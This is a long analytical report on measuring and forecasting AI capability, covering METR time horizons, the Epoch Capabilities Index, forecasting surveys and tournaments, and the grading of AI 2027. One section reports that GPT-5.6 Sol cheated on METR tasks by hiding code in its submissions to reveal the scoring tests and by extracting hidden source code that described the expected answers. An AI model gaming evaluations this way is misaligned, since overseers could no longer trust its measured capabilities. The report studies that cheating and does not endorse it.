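Nguyen and Fithian found a different flaw when they reanalysed the results of 26 models and estimated each task's difficulty from how often the models solved it. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flaw mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for the strongest models are close to METR's, and they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

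### Too few long tasks

To measure a horizon, researchers need tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot, and by early 2026 METR had too few of the harder kind. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had human completion times for just 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that this is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, a model two months older, but the interval was too wide to tell how much of the increase was real.

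With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The code had penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50 percent, so the mistake had made recent 50 percent horizons too long. It had also made 80 percent horizons too short.

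In the same analysis, Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The fitted curve has a fixed shape, so a few failures on very easy tasks make it slope more gently, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without the easy failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

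Removing the tasks that METR has made public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon even more, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of those tasks. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. METR concluded that a few tasks can greatly change a model's result, and now warns that measurements above 16 hours with this suite are unreliable.

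### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

In June, METR (2026) published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

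| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the tasks without cheating, while counting them as successes may credit a model with work it can't do. Excluding them, which seems fairer, removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most and left an interval too wide to be useful.

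METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgment is reasonable, but it partly assumes that the trend continued, so Sol cannot be used as evidence that it did.

### The November update

METR published its next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker where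 success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding longer tasks makes it possible to measure longer horizons, but the scale may not mean the same thing above 30 hours as below. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could level off again among longer tasks, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. A horizon could then grow from a week to a month with only a small improvement in the model.

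### Claude Mythos Preview at 80 percent

Sources disagree about the 80 percent horizon that METR measured for Mythos Preview. Blockchain News gives 3 hours and 6 minutes, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours. Naam gave a round number while describing a chart with a logarithmic scale, on which 3 and 4 hours are close together. Blockchain News is a weak source, but it probably copied such a precise figure from METR, so the measurement was probably a little over 3 hours. A different method of fitting the curve could also explain the gap, since METR found in March that reasonable alternatives raised recent models' 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. The uncertainty in either figure is therefore larger than the difference between them.

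### How the ECI works

The ECI has no human times in it. It rests on item-response theory, the statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates how able each model is and how difficult each benchmark is at the same time, from the scores alone. A basic version predicts

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The fit chooses the values that come closest to all the known scores.

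Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. Model A scores 73 percent on the first and 27 percent on the second, which is +1 and −1 in log-odds. Model B scores 88 and 50 percent, or +2 and 0. B is 1 unit ahead of A on both tests, and the second test is 2 units harder than the first for both models. Model C has taken only the second test and scores 73 percent, or +1. That puts it 1 unit ahead of B, so the formula predicts that it would score 95 percent on the first. The index can therefore compare new models with old ones that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

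The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, would not change any prediction, because only the difference between them matters. Epoch AI fixed the scale partly by giving the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. A gap of 10 points anywhere on the scale corresponds to roughly the same change in log-odds on a benchmark of suitable difficulty. Ratios between scores have no such interpretation, so a model with a score of 150 is not 15 percent better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

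Nguyen and Fithian point out that combining so many benchmarks makes the result hard to interpret. An ECI score does not correspond to any particular task. A single number also hides differences between skills, so a model that improves greatly at mathematics can rise as much as one that improves a little at everything. The index also depends on hard benchmarks, as METR's measure depends on long tasks, because saturated benchmarks such as FrontierMath Tier 4 add little information about the best models.

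The two measures are more similar than they look. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model from METR's data, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart can therefore be read as a chart of ability on software tasks, with hours as convenient labels. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon.

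### The faster trend since 2024

Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the ECI's 37 benchmarks show a faster trend from early 2024, when many people were saying that progress had hit a wall. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after that, at roughly 15 points a year. By Naam's rule of thumb, that is three doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every four months, close to METR's figure of 131 days. The agreement is good evidence that the acceleration was real, because flaws in METR's small set of tasks could not have produced a speed-up in the ECI. Both measures could still share a bias toward tasks that a program can check.

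Progress may have sped up again in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Todd, the model represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Its 80 percent time horizon was roughly three times that of Opus 4.6, which had managed about 1 hour two months earlier. A doubling time of 89 days predicts an increase by a factor of only 1.6 over that period.

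On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), however, Mythos Preview appeared to be close to the existing trend. Outsiders estimated its score at about 161. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and at a growth rate of 15 points a year, the best score would reach 160 eight months later. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus used the ECI estimate to argue against alarm, and also argued that succeeding half the time is a low bar.

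Todd's best guess was that the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. A reader of his essay pointed out a simpler reason. The estimate of 161 was converted from Anthropic's AECI figure, so both results came from the same data and differed only in which models Mythos Preview was compared with. It was a leap from Anthropic's earlier models, but it was about on trend for the best models from all companies, because Anthropic had been behind. The ECI estimate is therefore not independent evidence, but it suggests that much of the leap was catching up. The model cost about five times as much to use, and Todd also thought Anthropic might have trained it with an unusually large amount of computing power, an increase that a company cannot repeat every two months.

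Before METR measured Mythos Preview, Todd named some results that would point to a real acceleration. One was an 80 percent horizon of about 6 hours, but METR measured 3 or 4 hours. Another was the next one or two big releases also scoring above the ECI trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, close to the 166 expected from a rise of 15 points a year since GPT-5. By these two tests, progress in public models did not accelerate again in 2026.

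The data cannot rule out a smaller change. METR's 50 percent horizons were beyond their reliable range in the months in question, and a single model can be above the trend by chance. Zvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone can support a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He rejects that reading because of Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's investigation of the company found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

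## Surveys and tournaments that forecast AI capability

Several large groups of forecasters made numerical forecasts of AI capability, and most of them underestimated progress on tests. The main exception is a survey by the newsletter publisher AI Digest, whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held this tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views would change their minds, and whether people who forecast the next few years accurately hold different views about the long-term future from less accurate ones.

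By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On four of them, AI systems did much better than superforecasters or subject specialists had expected. The table shows the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
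| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave the Olympiad medal a probability of 2.3 percent and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent, so their Brier scores were (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. Both are very poor, since a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The two Brier scores are close, although the specialists' probability was 3.7 times as high. The logarithmic scores differ more, at 3.77 for the superforecasters and 2.45 for the specialists.

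Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were almost equally accurate. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions probably explain part of this. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the specialists' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

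Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with the risks that participants expected by 2100, so the tournament did not show whose long-term views to trust. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and specialists at 9 percent.

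### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to forecast what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 participants through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were self-selected and followed AI closely. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

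About half of the survey concerned five benchmarks related to AI research, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, which are described above. RE-Bench, from METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld consists of everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

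| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. On the log-odds scale, the median forecast was 0.57 too low for OSWorld and 0.55 too high for SWE-bench Verified. The largest error was for Cybench, where the median was 1.03 too low. The Cybench score rose by 2.14 in log-odds, about twice the 1.11 that the median implied.

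The RE-Bench and OSWorld results are less certain than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and other models released late in the year might have done better. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web data, so scores from different months are hard to compare.

#### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

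Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen participants and found two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some participants had argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others had wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would bring more scrutiny.

Participants who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that its tasks suited reasoning models, that companies were working hard to improve on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with these arguments and is unsure why the best score stopped near 81 percent. It suggests that the shortfall could be due to chance. It doubts that flawed questions were the cause, because separate analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent and the many models it has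 tested had together solved 87 percent of the problems. The 87 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has memorised a published fix can pass even a flawed test.

#### Reactions to o3

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterwards, so forecasters became more accurate but slightly overreacted. Their overreaction is partly excusable because the 25 percent came from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch AI later measured 18.7 percent at most.

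#### Calibration and views about the future

Participants could also give 80 percent intervals. The intervals contained the result 87 percent of the time for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86 percent for OSWorld, 77 percent for FrontierMath and 70 percent for Cybench. The average across the five benchmarks is 81 percent, so the people who gave intervals were well calibrated on benchmarks overall. Fewer than half of the participants gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. On AI companies' revenue, which the median forecast underestimated by almost half, only 58 percent of intervals contained the result.

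People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no more accurately than people who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). So although the benchmark forecasts were good, their accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer 2030 to 2040 as the date for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that a naive reading of the results would put AI on track for human-level intelligence in 2030, the participants' median date.

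AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second edition for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. It closed to new forecasts on 25 January 2026. Because the questions cover the whole year, the forecasts can't be fully compared with the results until the year ends.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Participants give a median forecast and usually other points on their probability distribution, and explain their reasoning in writing. The experts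 spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

#### FrontierMath

The median expert predicted that AI would score 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public predicted 50 percent. Only 23 percent of the experts gave a median forecast of 90 percent or more, which Murphy and colleagues count as saturation. The best score was already 94 percent in September 2026. Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark may account for some of the rise, but the experts' median forecast was clearly too low, since AI passed it more than three years early.

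Most of the panel expected less progress by the end of 2026 than the median AI Digest participant had expected by the end of 2025, even though the panel had better information. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026 and was more optimistic than most other members. The AI Digest median, from about eight months earlier, was 40 percent by the end of 2025.

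#### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming-contest problems that its developers update so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast that the best score on the benchmark's hard problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026).

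Todd gives a much higher figure, 53 percent by the end of 2025, but does not say which problems it covers. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best model solved 53 percent of the medium problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones, so Todd may have used a score for easier problems. Or a model may have solved 8 of 15 hard problems from a different quarter, which is also 53 percent. The 33 percent figure is safer to compare with the forecast because it clearly matches the question the panel received.

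Even the 33 percent rests on very little data. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5. Before that, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. One lucky solution adds almost 7 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval around 5 out of 15 runs from about 12 to 62 percent. A model that could really solve 14 percent of such problems would get 5 or more right about one time in 20, and the chance is higher when many models take the test and only the best result counts. The forecast was almost certainly too low for the question as written, since the institute says the final answer will be at least 33 percent. It is less certain that AI ability was five years ahead of the experts' expectations.

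#### The 80 percent time horizon

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which supports the more precise of the two published figures for the model. Todd dates the result to April, when Anthropic released Mythos.

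The median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 255 days between the survey's opening and the end of the year, which implies a doubling time of about 216 days. That is close to METR's long-run figure of seven months, but much slower than the 131 days for models released since 2023. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Todd's own forecast was 6 hours.

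The panel also forecast when the 80 percent horizon would reach 8 hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. With a doubling time of 131 to 196 days, the horizon would grow from 3.1 to 8 hours in six to nine months. Mythos might have been temporarily ahead of the trend, and METR has trouble measuring long tasks, but neither easily explains a delay of several years. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did here, whereas in the 2022 tournament they expected slower progress.

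#### The Millennium Prize Problems

In August and September 2025, the median expert on the panel gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030 and a 60 percent chance by 2040. If the Clay institute accepts the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proof as meeting the question's conditions, the 2027 forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81.

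LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises why panel members disagreed strongly about this question. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. They also thought that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. Those with low forecasts replied that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and thought the rest required new concepts, which existing language models could not produce. One participant argued that Olympiad problems, which a gifted student can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, are a different kind of challenge from problems that can occupy a whole career.

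Some low forecasts depended on procedure as much as on mathematics. Several participants considered a resolution by 2027 almost impossible whatever AI achieved, because of the Clay institute's two-year wait. A correct proof in 2026 would refute the claim that models of the existing kind could not do such work, but it would not refute the argument about the wait.

### Dates from AI researchers and Metaculus

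The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone, for example a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2070. AI Impacts fits a curve to each set of answers, then combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment.

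The method used to combine answers can greatly change the resulting forecast. Suppose one researcher is certain that a milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is certain it will arrive between 2098 and 2102. The average of their median dates is 2065. But if AI Impacts averages their probabilities for each year, the combined forecast reaches 50 percent in 2032.

Wording also affects forecasts, which is why AI Impacts' 2023 survey produced median dates of 2047 and 2116 for two closely related milestones. Different researchers answered the two questions, and earlier surveys had a similar gap, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

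A December 2024 survey covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a Millennium-type mathematical problem was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey. If mathematicians accept it, AI will have reached the milestone in less than two years instead of the expected 29 or so, a pace multiplier of about 17. That would be a very large error, but one question is too little to judge the researchers' other predictions by.

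On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave a median date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Some of the site's dates for general AI had moved later while AI was beating forecasts on benchmarks. There are at least two reasons why these trends might be consistent.

A forecaster's median date for general AI tends to move later as time passes. Suppose she thinks it has a 20 percent chance of arriving in any given year, which puts her median about 3.1 years away. If a year passes and it hasn't arrived, her median is still about 3.1 years away, so the date has moved a year later even though she hasn't changed her view of how fast AI is improving. The date moves earlier only if news of faster progress outweighs this effect.

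People can also expect high benchmark scores without believing that the scores bring general AI much closer. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and expects human-level AI to take several decades. LEAP's dates are another example of how slowly such views change. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Mathematics and programming benchmarks don't test most of that requirement.

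Metaculus also has an older set of forecasts on 111 AI progress questions, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so they had no overall bias. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the forecasts narrowly beat chance. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, where 0 is no better than chance and higher is better. Similar questions across the site averaged 2.17.

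Prieto doubts that these questions can support the conclusion that AI does well on tests but disappoints elsewhere. One of the computing measures was a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. The tournament does show that forecasters were underestimating benchmark scores well before 2025.

### Causes of the errors

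Some forecasts missed because forecasters ignored trends. Some AI Digest participants argued that Cybench was hard but did not consider how quickly scores were rising. In the 2022 tournament, individuals would on average have done at least as well by extending existing trends on every question.

Extending a trend requires choosing which past period to base it on. This became difficult in early 2025 because AI capability had grown faster since 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster growth would last. Todd says many of his forecasts were too low in large part because he set them about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

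The error from this compromise can be estimated from the ECI. Its best score rose by about 15 points a year on the faster trend, compared with about 8 before. A forecaster who chose the midpoint would expect a rise of about 17 points in 18 months, while the faster trend gives 22.5. By the rule of thumb that Naam reports, that 5-point difference corresponds to about one doubling of METR's 80 percent time horizon. The compromise was reasonable when the evidence was unclear, but became less so with each new model on the faster trend. By spring 2026 METR had published the shorter doubling times, yet LEAP's median forecast for the time horizon still implied the longer one.

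Misreading S-curves also made forecasts less accurate. Several LEAP members doubted that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem, noting that models scored below 10 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4. Those scores were on the flat early part of the S-curve, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98 percent about a year later.

Forecasters who know about S-curves can still be wrong. The AI Digest participants who expected about 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified applied the idea correctly, but their forecasts were too high. A forecaster also needs to know the rate of improvement and the highest score that a flawed test allows.

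These explanations rely on what forecasters wrote or remembered, and people may not know why they chose a number. The causes also overlap. For example, someone who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 percent and concludes that the test is hard has ignored a trend because the early part of an S-curve looks flat.

### Did almost everyone underestimate progress?

Todd claims that almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress over the 18 months to October 2026, especially superforecasters and the public. The LEAP forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro support his claim, as do the dates the researchers predicted for a major mathematical result. The 2022 tournament and the older Metaculus questions show the same error on benchmarks from an earlier period.

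The AI Digest survey does not fit the claim. Of its five medians, two were almost exact, two too low and one too high. It is also the fairest of these tests, because all five questions had the same deadline and AI Digest had chosen them in advance. Many of Todd's examples are forecasts for the end of 2026 or for 2030 that AI had already beaten. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong years before its deadline, but one that is too high cannot be proved wrong until then. An early count of wrong forecasts therefore includes more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often.

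This bias cannot explain every error, since the median expert's FrontierMath forecast was wrong by a wide margin and no later result can change that. But the bias is a reason to be careful about saying "almost everyone" until more questions reach their deadlines.

The AI Digest participants may have done better because they followed the field closely and mostly expected rapid progress. Their shorter forecasting period probably helped too, since small errors in a growth rate accumulate over time. But the shorter period cannot fully explain the difference, because the LEAP experts' forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 was also short-term and proved wrong within weeks.

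On FrontierMath, 2025 was also an easier year for the AI Digest participants to forecast than 2026. The best score rose from 24 to 41 percent in 2025 and then to 94 percent by September 2026. In log-odds, the second rise is about four times as large as the first, although the difference is exaggerated because some questions were corrected and log-odds are unreliable near 100 percent. The participants' accurate median forecasts for 2025 are therefore only limited evidence that they foresaw the progress in 2026.

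## Public scenarios and individual forecasters, graded

Individuals and small groups published many of the best-known AI forecasts in scenarios, essays and interviews. Unlike survey participants, these forecasters chose their own questions, and several later graded their own forecasts. *AI 2027* has the most detailed record of this kind. Its authors estimate that progress has run at 65 to 90 percent of the speed they described.

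### How the authors of AI 2027 measured its pace

Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave dates and numbers for many developments in their scenario. For each number they later estimated a pace multiplier.

The value of the leading AI company is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, about two and a half months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months. The multiplier is the predicted time divided by the actual time, 2.5 / 6, or about 0.42. Lifland has put the authors' figure at 0.44, and slightly different dates would explain the gap.

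AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 0.19 times the predicted pace.

A forecast's grade can also depend on what counts as the prediction. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they published with the scenario, on a graph that contained an error.

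*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put overall progress at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. The group first combined the results within each category, such as computing power, and then took the mean or median of the categories, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 100 percent, the other eight averaged about 53 percent.

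The authors prefer the lower figure because they are more certain about how much computing power companies will have than about how capable it will make their models. This is a good reason to give computing power less weight, but doing so is still a judgment, and it lowers the mean by at least nine points.

They also used the multiplier to adjust the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI takes over programming at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, at 33 months. At 65 percent of that speed, the two events would come after 32 and 51 months, in late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then moved both dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

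### Why the estimate rose

The authors revised their figure to about 75 percent in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of roughly 70 to 90 percent, depending on the choice of measures and how they were combined.

Part of the increase was real, because by spring 2026 the largest company valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario, and revenue, already slightly ahead in February, had moved further ahead. But the August figure also leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very low SWE-bench result, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing the SWE-bench result raises the average, while removing the computing power predictions, which were mostly on schedule, probably lowers it. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but it means that the February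 and August figures do not measure the same thing, so the rise from 65 percent overstates or understates the change by an unknown amount.

The authors rated most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 events as on pace. They were right that personal-assistant agents would struggle to attract users. They expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was about zero to two months. They think their early 2026 chapter on automated coding held up well but their mid-2026 chapter mostly did not. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which had not happened by August. Their estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close, since the ECI suggests a gap of about four months.

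### AI's contribution to AI research

*AI 2027* depends most on one measure, how much AI speeds up the software side of AI research. In the scenario, this research runs at 1.9 times normal speed by the end of 2026. One critic of the 65 percent figure pointed out that the authors had put progress on this measure at only 17 percent of the predicted pace. The critic argued that the 65 percent average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

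Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17 percent figure came mainly from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario. They later lowered that estimate, and now think the speedup grew about as steeply as they had predicted, but from a lower level.

Suppose the forecast was for uplift to rise from an estimated 1.20 to 1.50 in a year, but uplift reached only 1.25. Measured from the original estimate of 1.20, it rose by 0.05 instead of 0.30, or 17 percent of the predicted rise. If the true starting value was 1.00, it rose by 0.25, or 83 percent of the predicted rise.

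Their reply is convincing about the speed of change, but the error remains. A forecaster who overestimates the current level will expect later milestones too early even if she gets the growth rate right. Nobody can observe this uplift directly, so both the prediction and the result are the authors' estimates.

In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of their scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November. If METR is right, the forecasters' later model underestimated AI-driven acceleration, the measure on which their original scenario had seemed furthest from reality.

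### The scenario and its authors' own forecasts

A pace below 1 can still be faster than the authors expected. As Todd notes, the scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. Counting from April 2025, that is at least 57 months instead of 23, or a pace of 0.4 or less. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, expected the same milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. A pace of 0.65 or more was therefore faster than either Lifland or FutureSearch had expected, although it may not last until the milestone.

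The authors have since changed their dates several times. In January 2026, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, relaying a Guardian report, said they now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that agentic coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. In November, they and their co-authors all thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but changes of a year or more within a few months show how uncertain each date is.

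### Forecasts with probabilities

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI could do by the end of the year. In each of five fields, she named a task she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing and a harder one with about a 20 percent chance. She graded the predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

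| Field | 80 percent task | Status | 20 percent task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
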